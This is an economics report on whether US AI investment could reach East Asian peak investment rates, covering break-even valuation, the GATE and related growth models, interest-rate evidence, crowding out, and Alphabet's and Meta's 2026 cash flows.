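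An increase like Poland's would be about $860 billion a year in the United States, more than the four technology companies plan to spend in 2026. Poland's increase took nine years, with a war in a neighboring country. To win that much money from Congress, an AI program would need a similarly convincing threat or benefits that voters could see. Without either, a more realistic guide is Britain's struggle over 0.1% of GDP, which in the United States would be $33 billion a year, less than the cost of a one-gigawatt data center.

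## How high can a country's investment rate go in peacetime?

China invested 46.6 percent of its GDP in 2011, and Singapore invested close to 50 percent in the 1980s. The American rate is 21.4 percent. If the United States matched China's peak and the whole increase went to AI, AI spending would reach about 26 percent of GDP. Households would have to give up more than a third of their consumption, or the country would have to borrow a similar amount abroad. Chinese housing, which accounted for 13 percent of GDP in the late 2010s, is a better guide to how large one sector can become.

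### Peak and sustained rates

The investment rate is a country's spending on new fixed assets, such as houses, roads, machines and software, divided by GDP. Some of the figures below also include changes in stocks of unsold goods, which usually alter the rate by one or two percentage points.

The Chinese figures come from CEIC's *China Investment*, which compiles official data, and the IMF's yearly review, *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026). The Soviet figures come from Allen's *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (2001). Singapore's older figures come from Kasa's *Does Singapore Invest Too Much?* (1997), and its latest comes from Statista's *Gross capital formation as share of GDP in Singapore*. The American rate is calculated from the Federal Reserve's *IMA Tables* (2026). The Japanese and South Korean rates are approximate figures from national accounts.

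| Country | Peak | Sustained level | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | nearly 50% (1980s) | 37% average over about 20 years | 21% (2022) |
| China | 46.6% (2011) | 38.9% average, 1952–2024 | 38.8% (2025) |
| South Korea | about 40% (1991) | above 35%, 1990–1997 | about 30% |
| Japan | about 39% (1970) | above 30%, 1960s and 1970s | about 26% |
| Soviet Union | 35% (1989) | 22% in 1950, then rising | – |
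| United States | – | – | 21.4% (early 2026) |

The United States' investment rate is close to normal. The median country invests 23.4 percent of GDP, according to Factshot's *How much of the economy goes to investment?*, which uses World Bank data.

The Soviet rates are the least reliable. Planners set Soviet prices, so the rate depends on how researchers value a tractor against a loaf of bread. Estimates for 1950 range from 15 to 22 percent. Soviet statisticians also underestimated inflation in machinery and construction, and one critic argued that much of the reported growth in investment after 1970 never happened. Allen found that adjusting for the missing inflation made little difference to his conclusions.

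Price conversions can distort East Asian figures too. Singapore's investment in 1960 was about 10 percent of GDP at the country's own prices. In the Penn World Table, a database that revalues each country's output at international prices, it was 46 percent (FRED's *Share of Gross Capital Formation at Current Purchasing Power Parities for Singapore* (2026)).

### How each economy paid for it

A country has to save whatever it invests or borrow it from abroad:

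investment = household saving + company saving + government saving + net foreign borrowing.

The Soviet state controlled output directly. In the 1930s, it raised the share of machinery and building materials that went back into making more of them from 7 to 23 percent. It gave factories output targets and the credit to meet them, even at a loss, which put underemployed villagers to work. It also forced peasants onto collective farms and took much of their harvest at low prices. Allen simulated how each policy affected the capital stock outside farming in 1939, in billions of rubles:

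- no new policies: 163
- more investment in heavy industry: 259
- output targets and easy credit as well: 318
- collective farms as well: 344

Collectivization, which contributed to a famine that killed millions, therefore added only 8 percent. Allen also estimates that consumption per person rose by a quarter during the 1930s, although older research found no increase. If he is right, the Soviet Union raised investment partly by using idle labor, as the United States did early in the Second World War.

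Singapore required workers and their employers to pay into a savings program, the Central Provident Fund, and by 1997 they together paid in 40 percent of wages. Foreign companies supplied about a quarter of fixed investment in the 1980s and over 60 percent of investment in manufacturing, which reduced the amount Singaporeans had to save.

South Korea relied more on foreign loans than Japan did, and its foreign debt reached about half of its output by the mid-1980s. Its government controlled the banks and directed cheap credit to exporters. Japan borrowed little abroad during its boom. Its households saved about a fifth of their disposable income in the early 1970s, and its companies reinvested much of their profit.

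China kept deposit rates low. In late 2011, a one-year deposit paid 3.5 percent while prices rose 5.4 percent over the year, which shifted purchasing power from savers to borrowers. Households still saved heavily, partly because public pensions and health insurance were limited. China's national saving was 42.1 percent of GDP in 2025. The IMF estimates that higher social spending and easier access to city services for rural migrants could raise consumption by up to 3 percent of GDP.

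The United States saves much less. Gross saving was 17 percent of GDP in early 2026, and almost all of it offset wear on existing assets. Federal government saving was negative 5.7 percent of GDP, so a smaller deficit would be the most direct way to free money for investment. A compulsory savings program that took 10 percent of wages would add about 4 percent of GDP to national saving, but only if households didn't cut their other saving.

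### Does more investment stop paying off?

Economists separate the effect of investment from that of better methods with growth accounting:

productivity growth = output growth − *α* × capital growth − (1 − *α*) × labor growth,

where *α* is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital. Young, in *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995), applied this to four East Asian economies. Singapore's output grew by about 8.7 percent a year from 1966 to 1990. Capital contributed 5.6 points, and more and better-educated workers contributed 2.9, which left only 0.2 for productivity. South Korea's productivity growth of 1.7 percent was respectable but not exceptional.

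In a 1994 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Paul Krugman used Young's findings to argue that East Asia's rapid growth could not last, because a country that has raised its investment rate from 10 to 40 percent of GDP can't do so again.

The economist Chang-Tai Hsieh replied in 2002 that diminishing returns should have lowered Singapore's return on capital, but it had not fallen. Estimating productivity growth from wages and returns to capital raised the figure for Singapore by more than 2 percentage points a year but barely changed South Korea's. Krugman was right that growth would slow, but slower growth doesn't mean the investment was wasted. Singapore now has a higher GDP per person than the United States, and its investment rate has fallen by about half.

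Kasa instead tested whether a country's investment persistently exceeds its income from capital, which would mean the country puts more into its assets than it gets out. Singapore's investment averaged 37 percent of GDP and its capital income 35.5 percent, so Kasa could not rule out overinvestment. By the same test, the United States has plenty of room to invest more. Its capital income before depreciation was about 42 percent of GDP in early 2026, twice its investment, although the income figure includes some pay for the work of the self-employed. American investment would exceed that income if it reached China's peak rate.

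### Two explanations of the Soviet slowdown

Soviet output grew by 5.7 percent a year in the 1950s but by only 2.0 percent a year in the early 1980s, even though the capital stock was still growing by 6.3 percent. Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, attribute the slowdown to falling returns on capital. The Soviet Union relied on capital no more than Japan or South Korea did, but its factories were poor at substituting machines for workers.

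The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily an economy can substitute capital for labor. Easterly and Fischer's estimate for the Soviet Union was about 0.4, compared with 1 or more for Japan and other rich economies. The table shows the effect of adding capital while the number of workers stays fixed. It uses the production function in Allen's paper and sets initial capital, labor and output to 1.

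| Capital | Output if *σ* = 0.4 | Output if *σ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 2.42 |
| 8 | 1.89 | 3.78 |

With the lower elasticity, no amount of capital can double output. The growth models in which AI does workers' jobs avoid this limit.

Allen thinks bad investment made the elasticity look lower than it was. From the 1960s on, planners renovated old factories instead of building new ones, although expanding an old steelworks cost 55 percent more than adding the same capacity at a new site. They also spent enormous sums on Siberian minerals. Between 1975 and 1985, the coal industry's capital grew by 62 percent and its workforce by a quarter, but its output rose by only 4 percent. From those totals alone, a statistician would conclude that machines could not replace workers.

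The estimate of 0.4 is also uncertain. Nintil, a blog with a series on the Soviet economy, describes a later correction of Easterly and Fischer's data that raises the elasticity to about Japan's level. Still, Soviet factories did face labor shortages, and the share of first-shift jobs left unfilled rose from 1 percent in 1960 to 12 percent in 1985.

A high investment rate doesn't by itself stop growth. Japan invested about as much of its output as the Soviet Union did, and its output per person rose from two thirds of the Soviet level in 1950 to two and a half times the Soviet level in 1989.

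### China's rising investment per unit of growth

Analysts often divide a country's investment rate by its growth rate to see how much investment accompanies each percentage point of growth. Asia Times' *Don't use GDP to judge China's strength* (2026) puts China's ratio at about 3.9 in 2000–2007, 7.2 in 2019 and about 8.5 now. South Korea's was 3.2 during its boom. IMF figures for China give a ratio of 7.8 in 2025 (38.8 ÷ 5.0), and IMF projections give 11.5 in 2030 (39.1 ÷ 3.4).

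Rhodium Group's *China's Economy* estimates that China really grew by 2.5 to 3.0 percent in 2025, which would put the ratio between 13 and 16. That range is too high because it corrects the growth rate but not the investment rate, and Rhodium attributes most of the gap in growth to overstated investment.

A high ratio does not prove waste either. The United States invested 21.8 percent of GDP in 2024 and grew by 2.8 percent, so its ratio was also 7.8. Rich economies grow slowly, and much of their investment replaces old assets. China's ratio is more worrying because the country is still much poorer than the United States, and because debt outside the financial sector rose from 272 to 313 percent of GDP between 2020 and 2025.

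### What it would take in the United States

Suppose American investment rose to one of these East Asian rates and the entire increase went to AI, adding to the 1.3 percent of GDP that may already be spent on it domestically. If output didn't change, either household consumption (now 68.1 percent of GDP) would have to fall or net foreign borrowing (now 3.4 percent) would have to rise. The last column shows a slower alternative, in which total household consumption stays constant while the economy grows by 2.5 percent a year.

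| New investment rate | Extra investment per year | AI's share of GDP | Cut in consumption | Or foreign borrowing, share of GDP | Or years of frozen consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26.4% (5 points more) | $1.7 trillion | 6.3% | 7% | 8.4% | 3 |
| 37% (Singapore's average) | $5.1 trillion | 16.9% | 23% | 19.0% | 11 |
| 46.6% (China's peak) | $8.3 trillion | 26.5% | 37% | 28.6% | 19 |

Matching China's peak investment rate of 46.6 percent of GDP would mean raising the American rate of 21.4 percent by 25.2 points. That increase equals 37 percent of American consumption, which is 68.1 percent of GDP. Borrowing that amount from abroad would bring total American foreign borrowing to about $9.4 trillion a year, or roughly 8 percent of world output. American foreign borrowing peaked at about 6 percent of GDP in 2006, so even the smallest increase in the table would set a record if it were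 financed entirely from abroad.

Some of the adjustment is already happening through trade. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) finds that the inflation-adjusted trade deficit rose to $1.32 trillion, close to its record, mostly because of imported chips and related products.

Raising the investment rate by 5 percentage points of GDP looks possible if it happens gradually, since consumption would need to stay flat for only three years, or grow more slowly for longer. East Asian countries made the larger increases while their economies were growing by 8 to 10 percent a year, so consumption could rise quickly even as its share of GDP fell.

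### Why total investment says little about one sector

AI spending can also grow while total investment stays the same share of GDP. The four largest technology companies raised their capital spending from about $250 billion in 2024 to a planned $730 billion in 2026, but total American investment was 21.4 percent of GDP in both the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2026. Other investment must have fallen as a share of GDP by about as much as AI investment rose.

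High national rates also combine many kinds of investment that use different workers and materials. Lowy Institute's *China's high investment rate* divides investment into three parts, as shares of GDP:

| | Business | Public | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2015–2019 | 15% | 17% | 13% |
| South Korea, 1976–1980 | 15% | 6% | 7% |
| Taiwan, 1971–1975 | 9% | 12% | 5% |

American business investment was 14.1 percent of GDP in early 2026, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product* (2026). The definitions differ, but the United States already invests almost as much in business assets as China did. Most of China's extra investment went into housing and public works, so its total rate is weak evidence that a country could put another 25 percent of GDP into computers.

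### The largest single sectors

Housing and railways have the largest well-documented shares:

| Sector | Share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Chinese housing, 2015–2019 average | 13% |
| Irish and Spanish housing, around 2006 | about 12% or more |
| British railways, 1847 | 7.3% |
| American housing, 2005 | about 6.6% |
| American railroads, 1871 | 5.9% |
| AI in the United States, 2026 | about 1.3% |

In the United States, 13 percent of GDP would be $4.3 trillion a year, about six times what the four technology companies plan to spend in 2026. Writers sometimes quote a much higher figure for China, 29 percent of GDP, from the economists Kenneth Rogoff and Yuanchen Yang. That figure covers all activity connected with real estate, including services and the industries that supply builders, so it isn't comparable with the investment figures in the other rows.

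Chinese families put their savings into apartments partly because bank deposits paid so little. They usually paid before the building was finished, which gave developers money to start the next one. Local governments sold the land and came to depend on the income. When sales fell after 2021, buyers were left waiting for homes they had already paid for. Local governments' financing from land sales dropped from 2.4 percent of GDP in 2020 to 0.7 percent in 2025. The IMF recommends that the central government spend 5 percent of GDP to protect homebuyers and resolve the crisis.

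China could expand housing more easily than the United States could expand AI. China could make its own cement and steel and had millions of construction workers, while the United States imports most of its AI chips from a few suppliers. Families also wanted the apartments as homes or savings, so developers didn't need the buildings to earn enough to pay for replacements six years later.

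## How much would it be worth investing in AI if it could transform the economy?

A 10 percent chance of permanently raising output by 10 percent justifies spending up to 12.5 percent of one year's GDP, or about $4.1 trillion in the United States. Investors who expect to keep only a tenth of the gain would spend at most about $410 billion. The optimal investment is far higher in models where AI eventually does all work. In one of them, GATE, it is almost a quarter of world output immediately, about 25 times the worldwide spending expected for 2026.

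### A break-even rule

Suppose AI spending has a probability *p* of raising output by a share *g* in every future year. Economists value such a stream by dividing the yearly gain by a discount rate *r*, the return that the same money could earn elsewhere. The most worth spending is then

spending as a share of one year's GDP = *p* × *g* ÷ *r*.

With a 10 percent chance of a 10 percent gain in GDP and a discount rate of 8 percent, it would be worth investing up to 12.5 percent of one year's GDP in total (0.10 × 0.10 ÷ 0.08). Spread over five years, that is 2.5 percent a year, slightly more than the 2.2 percent of GDP that the four largest technology companies plan to spend in 2026.

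The rule also gives the probability of a gain needed to justify a given amount of spending. One year of spending at 2.2 percent of GDP is worthwhile for society if the chance of the 10 percent gain is at least 1.8 percent. Investors who keep a tenth of the gain need an 18 percent chance. Companies also earn ordinary income from renting out computing power, so their spending doesn't prove that they expect a transformation.

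The answer changes a lot with details that the rule leaves out:

| Case | Break-even spending, share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|
| Original example | 12.5% |
| The gain starts ten years later | 5.8% |
| The gain grows by 2.5 percent a year with the economy | 18.2% |
| Investors demand 12 percent a year because of the risk | 8.3% |
| The spending only brings the gain forward by one year | about 1% |

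The last row matters most if AI would transform the economy anyway. Society then pays for an earlier date, not for the whole gain.

Waiting can also be worth more than investing at once. Suppose the project costs 10 percent of GDP and has a one-in-ten chance of paying off. Investing now has an expected profit of 2.5 percent of GDP. If a year's delay would reveal whether AI will succeed, investors could spend the money only if it will, and the expected profit would rise to 10.6 percent of GDP after discounting for the delay. But investors may learn little by waiting if the only way to find out is to build the machines, and a rival may take the market in the meantime.

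Under the rule, a single investment produces a permanent gain, but servers last about six years. Replacing them lowers the justified spending more for a small, reliable gain than for a long shot. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2 percent to American GDP over ten years. If a 2 percent gain were certain and immediate, the rule would justify spending 25 percent of a year's GDP. Replacing the servers every six years, at 65 percent of the original cost, lowers this to about 12 percent. For the long shot, the justified spending falls only from 12.5 to 11 percent, because the owners would stop replacing servers if it failed.

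Even a gain as small as Acemoglu's upper limit would therefore justify more than five years of spending at the 2026 rate, if society received the whole gain. If investors paid for everything and kept only a tenth of the gain, their share would justify about six months of spending.

### How GATE turns investment into output

The break-even rule takes the probability and the gain as given. *GATE: An Integrated Assessment Model for AI Automation* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates how investment would produce the gain. In its model of the world economy, money buys computing power, which lets AI do more kinds of work, and the extra output pays for more investment.

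Money can buy chips or pay for research. Hardware research makes new chips cheaper per calculation, while software research makes every chip more useful, including old ones. Erdil and colleagues combine both gains in "effective compute", the number of calculations adjusted for better algorithms. Chips wear out at a rate of 30 percent a year.

Rapid expansion is expensive because chip factories and their suppliers take time to grow. If *x* is the new computing power added in a year relative to the existing stock, the cost of each unit rises by a factor of

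((1 + *ax*)^*χ* − 1) ÷ (*χax*),

where the default values are *a* = 2 and *χ* = 4. Adding a tenth of the existing stock in a year raises the unit cost by a factor of 1.3. Adding half raises it by 3.75, and doubling the stock raises it tenfold. At the fastest rates, ten times as much money buys only about 1.8 times as much new computing power. This is close to the slowest supply response in the wartime example above, so GATE does not assume that chipmakers can supply whatever investors want.

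AI's abilities depend on the size of the largest training run. Under the default assumptions, AI can do 10 percent of the economy's tasks until a run reaches about 10^30.5 effective calculations. Each tenfold increase after that adds roughly 15 percentage points, until AI can do every task at 10^36.5, about 60 billion times the largest run at the start of 2025. Up to a limit, developers can make up for a tenfold cut in training computation by using 100 times as much computation to run the AI.

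The remaining chips run "digital workers" on the tasks that AI can do. GATE treats tasks as complements, which means that plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. The tasks that only humans can do therefore hold back the rest. With GATE's default settings, unlimited digital workers and a fixed stock of other capital, the model's production formula gives these upper limits:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Output if displaced workers take other tasks | Output if displaced workers stop working |
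|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 45 | 10 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, so the case for enormous investment depends on whether AI can do those too.

An imaginary planner decides each year how much output people consume and how much goes to chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner tries to give households the most valuable consumption over time, discounting the future by 5 percent a year. An extra dollar matters less to a richer household, and in the default settings, doubling a household's consumption cuts the value of one more dollar by 63 percent. The planner keeps investing until the last dollar invested is worth as much in future consumption as it would be if people spent it today.

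### What GATE recommends

In the GATE model, the ideal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. The figure is 20 percent in *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's article announcing the model, and Epoch AI calls it unrealistic. In both versions, the spending comes well before AI produces much, and some of the money is diverted from ordinary investment.

The planner hurries because each year of delay is expensive. If full automation doubled output, reaching it one year sooner would add output equal to a year of today's GDP. Potlogea and Ho argue more simply that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year and that fully automated AI would capture much of this.

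Two optional settings make the planner more cautious. An "R&D wedge" makes research look less productive than it is, to imitate companies that can't keep all the benefits of their discoveries. This setting alone barely changes investment in 2025. Adding a 50 percent chance that AI can never do more than 30 percent of tasks lowers investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, still around 16 times the actual figure for 2026.

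The wedge applies only to research, so its small effect is weaker evidence than it seems. The planner still counts the full benefit of every chip, whereas a company that owns a data center may have to pass much of that benefit on to customers. GATE therefore doesn't test whether private investors would spend close to the recommended amount.

Other settings matter more, and researchers know little about them. Users can set the computation needed for full automation anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41, a factor of 100 million. They can also change how well tasks substitute for one another. Depending on that setting, output with half of all tasks automated can reach at most 1.7 to 15 times its original level.

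Epoch AI warns in GATE's documentation that the model's results are conditional, not forecasts, and that its solver can make errors. Potlogea and Ho consider one default result, 23 percent world economic growth in 2027, extremely unlikely. They still think the simulations are some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

### Models with limits on spending

In Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), AI reaches full automation with far less than a quarter of world output spent on it. The model assumes a path for investment instead of calculating the best one. Once AI can do about 6 percent of tasks, worldwide spending on AI chips is assumed to grow by 26 percent a year, doubling every three years. Davidson bases this rate on chip sales, the time needed to build factories and the growth of munitions production in wartime. He also caps spending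 on the largest training run at about 1 percent of world GDP and spending on hardware research at another 1 percent.

The four largest technology companies have recently increased their spending by about 70 percent a year, so Davidson's growth rate was too low for the early years. His cap on a single training run, 1 percent of world GDP, is over $1 trillion. That is still well above the hundreds of billions of dollars that Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects the largest models of 2030 will require.

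Even with these limits, AI in Davidson's median simulation takes only three years to go from being able to automate 20 percent of mental tasks to being able to automate all of them. AI does part of the research on chips and software, which speeds up progress without a matching rise in spending. If this is right, much of the spending that GATE recommends would make the transformation happen sooner, and society should value that spending by the number of years it saves.

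The two models also differ in how much a shortage of machines and buildings would limit growth. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI workers with no additional physical capital would raise GDP about sixfold, while GATE has no such ceiling. A sixfold gain would still justify huge investment, but GATE's planner would have less reason to keep adding digital workers if they soon ran short of equipment.

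### Investment when automation comes on its own

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, assume that investment makes automation more productive but doesn't affect how fast it advances. Households in their model decide only how much to save. They compare four cases: automation that never finishes, full automation in 20 years, full automation in five, and a sudden wave that leaves many hard tasks to humans.

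The value of automation then depends on how much capital the economy has. In one of their examples, automating everything only doubles output if the economy has equal amounts of capital and labor, but raises it elevenfold if there is ten times as much capital as labor. The gain is larger because machines that had few uses can now do every job.

Once AI can do all work, the best share of output to invest settles at

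(*A* − *ρ* − *δ* + *ηδ*) ÷ (*Aη*),

where *A* is yearly output per dollar of capital, *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is wear and *η* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they grow richer. If $4 of capital produces $1 a year, GATE's default values for the other terms give 63 percent of output. Raising *η* from 1.45 to 3 lowers the share to 44 percent, slightly less than China's peak investment rate of 46.6 percent.

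These shares cover all investment, including factories, robots and replacements for old equipment, and they apply only after full automation, so they don't justify spending 63 percent of today's output on chips. Korinek and Suh also expect the high early returns on computing power to fall to those of ordinary capital once companies build enough of it, though this could take a long time.

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI to DICE, a well-known model of the economy and the climate. In this model, the ideal share of output to invest in AI first falls and later rises. It falls because research pays off well at first but new ideas become harder to find. It rises later because automation gradually spreads and increases the share of income that goes to capital.

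GATE leaves out AI's effect on productivity outside AI itself, while DICE-AI includes it. Both models assume large benefits from AI, but one implies that the investment rate should rise over the coming years and the other implies that it should fall. That difference is a reason not to use either model to set this year's budget.

### Tasks that resist automation

Potlogea and Ho say that growth in GATE can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, in reply to critics who expect the remaining human tasks to hold back the economy. But if automation stopped at 30 percent, output could rise by at most 80 percent before the economy built more ordinary capital, according to the table of limits above, and three years of growth at 22 percent would reach that limit.

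An 80 percent gain would still be worth ten years of GDP by the break-even rule, so the case for investment holds even if humans still have to do some tasks. A better objection is that AI might not do even 30 percent of tasks cheaply and in almost unlimited amounts. Many jobs need robots as well as software, but GATE assumes that AI without a body can replace any worker. Companies also take time to reorganize, as factories did when they switched to electric motors.

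*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) attributes the gap between Acemoglu's modest estimates and more dramatic ones to assumptions about which tasks AI can do, how well those tasks substitute for one another, how quickly companies adopt AI and whether AI speeds up innovation. People who disagree on these assumptions will disagree on how much to invest, even if they use the same discount rate.

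### Private and social returns

Competition usually makes AI worth less to investors than to society. If several companies offer equally good models, they have to lower their prices, and customers keep most of the gain. The investment can then be good for the country and bad for shareholders, as many of Britain's railways were.

Private returns can also exceed the gain to society. Suppose an AI system costs $10,000 a year and replaces a worker who earned $50,000. The employer saves $40,000. If the worker finds another job that produces $50,000, the economy also gains $40,000. If the worker never works again, the economy produces the same amount as before but has used $10,000 of resources on the AI system. The $50 trillion that workers earn is therefore a poor measure of what society would gain from replacing them.

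Rivalry can also push spending too high when companies overestimate their chances of winning. If winning is worth $400 billion, four equally matched companies should each spend no more than $100 billion. But if each believes it has a 50 percent chance, each could spend up to $200 billion. Together they would spend $800 billion, twice what the prize is worth.

Uncertain demand makes both mistakes more likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) identifies future demand as the key variable in AI companies' plans.

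### Costs to third parties

Pollution, fraud and other harms to outsiders reduce the social return but not necessarily the private one. The largest possible harm is a catastrophe. In the original example, a 10 percent chance of a 10 percent gain adds 1 percent to expected yearly output. A 1 percent chance of permanently ending all production would cancel that gain, before counting the lives lost.

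Larger gains can't offset much more risk, because extra money matters less to people as they get richer. At GATE's default setting, each year of unlimited wealth is worth only 2.2 times what people now consume in a year. If people value a year of life at five times their yearly consumption, a 10 percent chance of unlimited wealth justifies at most a 4.4 percent risk of extinction.

GATE's planner doesn't account for such risks, and Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that the risks count against higher investment. Other economists include them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites Jones (2024), who weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction, and Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), who show that slow adoption may be best when harms are uncertain and developers don't bear all of them. Spending on safety could also change the calculation, since reducing the risk may be worth more per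 dollar than getting the gains sooner.

### Do the models assume their own conclusion?

Erdil and colleagues assume that AI can do every task once it has enough effective compute. With the uncertainty setting on, the planner may doubt this, but the simulated world still always allows full automation eventually. GATE can therefore estimate how much to invest if AI can replace all workers, but not how likely it is that AI can do so.

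Potlogea and Ho answer that they added many of the skeptics' obstacles and still found rapid growth. They also point out that some AI researchers consider GATE too cautious, because it rules out AI that rapidly improves its own software without more chips. Both points show that the result doesn't depend on one optimistic detail. But the added obstacles only slow the path to full automation and don't block it, and GATE could still be wrong even though it is criticized from both sides.

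The gap between the recommended $25 trillion and actual spending could mean that investors are making an enormous mistake or that the model omits something they know. Potlogea and Ho suggest reasons such as future regulation, taxes on unusually high profits and the cost of robots, but they can't identify the main one. An error in the model seems at least as likely as such a large mistake by investors.

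### What interest rates imply

Interest rates offer a way to check what investors expect without relying on a model of AI. People who expect to be much richer have little reason to save, so lenders must offer them higher rates. People who expect to die soon also have less reason to save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this argument to estimate when markets expect transformative AI. In simplified form,

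real interest rate = impatience + *η* × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction,

where the real rate is the rate after inflation. If impatience is 1 percent and *η* is 1, growth of 2 percent a year implies a rate of 3 percent. Growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent.

In January 2023, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

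The test is good at ruling out confidence in early transformation but poor at ruling out a modest chance of it. Suppose growth will be 2 percent for 15 years and then either stay there or jump to 30 percent for the next 15. The 30-year real rate would be:

| Probability of the jump | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.3% |
| 100% | 17.0% |

A 10 percent chance that AI transforms the economy barely changes interest rates, because a bond payment is worth almost nothing to people who have become extremely rich. Investors value the bond mainly for what it pays in the 90 percent of cases where growth stays normal. Low rates are therefore compatible with the 10 percent chance in the break-even example and don't show that AI investment is too high.

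Interest rates could also stay low despite a chance of rapid growth, because a small chance of long stagnation would lower them. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If growth brought mostly new products, for example, people might save more now to buy them later.

Investors might also save more to own part of the AI economy. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that each household's control of AI labor will depend on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households then compete to accumulate wealth and accept lower returns from productive capital in exchange for a larger share of that labor. They want more interest before they will lend their money instead, so one-year interest rates in the main scenarios rise to between 10 and 16 percent,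 compared with about 3 percent without the competition. If Maresca is right, low rates are stronger evidence that investors don't expect a transformation soon.

Later market data do not clearly show that investors expect AI to transform the economy. The real yield on 30-year US government bonds rose from about 1.5 percent in early 2023 to about 2.5 percent in 2025. In the simple example, the chance of transformation would have to rise from zero to about a quarter to explain this increase, but government deficits and central bank policy also affect yields. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked for a more direct link in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* by studying bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release, the opposite of what would happen if each new model made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction.

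## What would AI investment of several percent of GDP displace?

Raising American AI investment by 3 percent of GDP would use another $990 billion or so worth of goods and labor each year. The country would have to produce that much more, import it, or give up other spending. So far it has imported most of the computing equipment. Investment outside AI has shrunk as a share of GDP, although tariffs and high mortgage rates probably explain part of that decline.

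### The national accounts constraint

The formula GDP = C + I + G + (X − M) holds by definition. Splitting private investment into AI and everything else, and writing Δ for a change, gives

ΔAI investment = ΔGDP − ΔC − ΔG − Δother investment + Δ(M − X).

Extra AI investment requires more output, less household consumption, less government spending, less other investment or more net imports. The table shows how much each would have to change if it alone supplied the 3 percent of GDP.

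| Source of the extra 3% | Size now, share of GDP | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100% | 3% more |
| Household consumption | 68% | 4.4% less |
| Government purchases | about 17% | 18% less |
| Private investment outside AI | about 17% | 18% less |
| Net imports | about 3% | twice as much |

Government purchases exclude pensions and other payments to households, so cutting those would work through consumption.

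In practice, several of these would change at once. Suppose computing equipment accounts for 68 percent of the spending, as it does at a typical AI campus, and 90 percent of that equipment is imported, the share Fiori and colleagues estimate for American high-tech equipment. The imported equipment would then equal 1.8 percent of GDP, and American workers and factories would have to supply the other 1.2 percent, about $380 billion. If half of that were extra output, other American spending would fall by 0.6 percent of GDP.

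A gradual increase might not require cuts to other spending. If AI investment rose by 3 percent of GDP over three years while the economy grew by 2.5 percent a year, all other spending could still grow by about 1.5 percent a year, even without extra imports.

### Higher interest rates and scarce inputs

Crowding out can happen through interest rates. AI companies compete with home builders, factories and governments for savings, which pushes rates up until some borrowers drop out, residents save more or foreigners lend more. In simplified form,

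rise in the interest rate = *D* ÷ (*i* + *s* + *f*),

where *D* is the extra demand for funds as a percentage of GDP. The other terms are responses to a rate increase of one percentage point, also in percent of GDP: *i* is the fall in other investment, *s* the rise in domestic saving and *f* the extra foreign lending. With invented values of 1.5, 0.5 and 2, an extra 3 percent of GDP has these effects:

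| | With foreign lending | Without foreign lending |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in interest rates | 0.75 points | 1.5 points |
| Fall in other investment | 1.1% of GDP | 2.3% of GDP |
| Rise in domestic saving | 0.4% of GDP | 0.8% of GDP |
| Extra foreign lending | 1.5% of GDP | none |

Foreign lending protects home builders but can hurt exporters. Foreigners need dollars to invest in the United States, so the dollar rises and American goods become more expensive abroad.

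AI investment can also crowd out other spending by competing for scarce inputs, even if interest rates don't move. When a data center developer outbids a hospital for a transformer, the hospital has to wait or pay more. How long this lasts depends on how quickly suppliers can expand.

Idle capacity weakens both effects. If electricians are out of work, hiring them raises output without taking them from another project. Their new income also adds to saving, which funds part of the investment. But the idle workers need the right skills, and electricians may not be available even when the overall job market is weak. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, while specialty contractors for nonresidential buildings added 8,800.

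### How AI companies are paying

In October 2026, Alphabet and Meta both reported negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more cash on capital projects than their operations generated. The table uses Gerut's *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026) and *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026).

| Third quarter of 2026 | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $42.3 billion | $32.8 billion |
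| Capital expenditure | $51.4 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$9.1 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Free cash flow in the previous quarter | −$5.9 billion | $0.8 billion |

Both companies were profitable. Alphabet earned $26.2 billion in the quarter, and Meta earned $9.9 billion despite a $10 billion charge for a legal settlement. AI spending may not have been the only cause of Meta's negative cash flow, depending on how much of the settlement it paid in cash.

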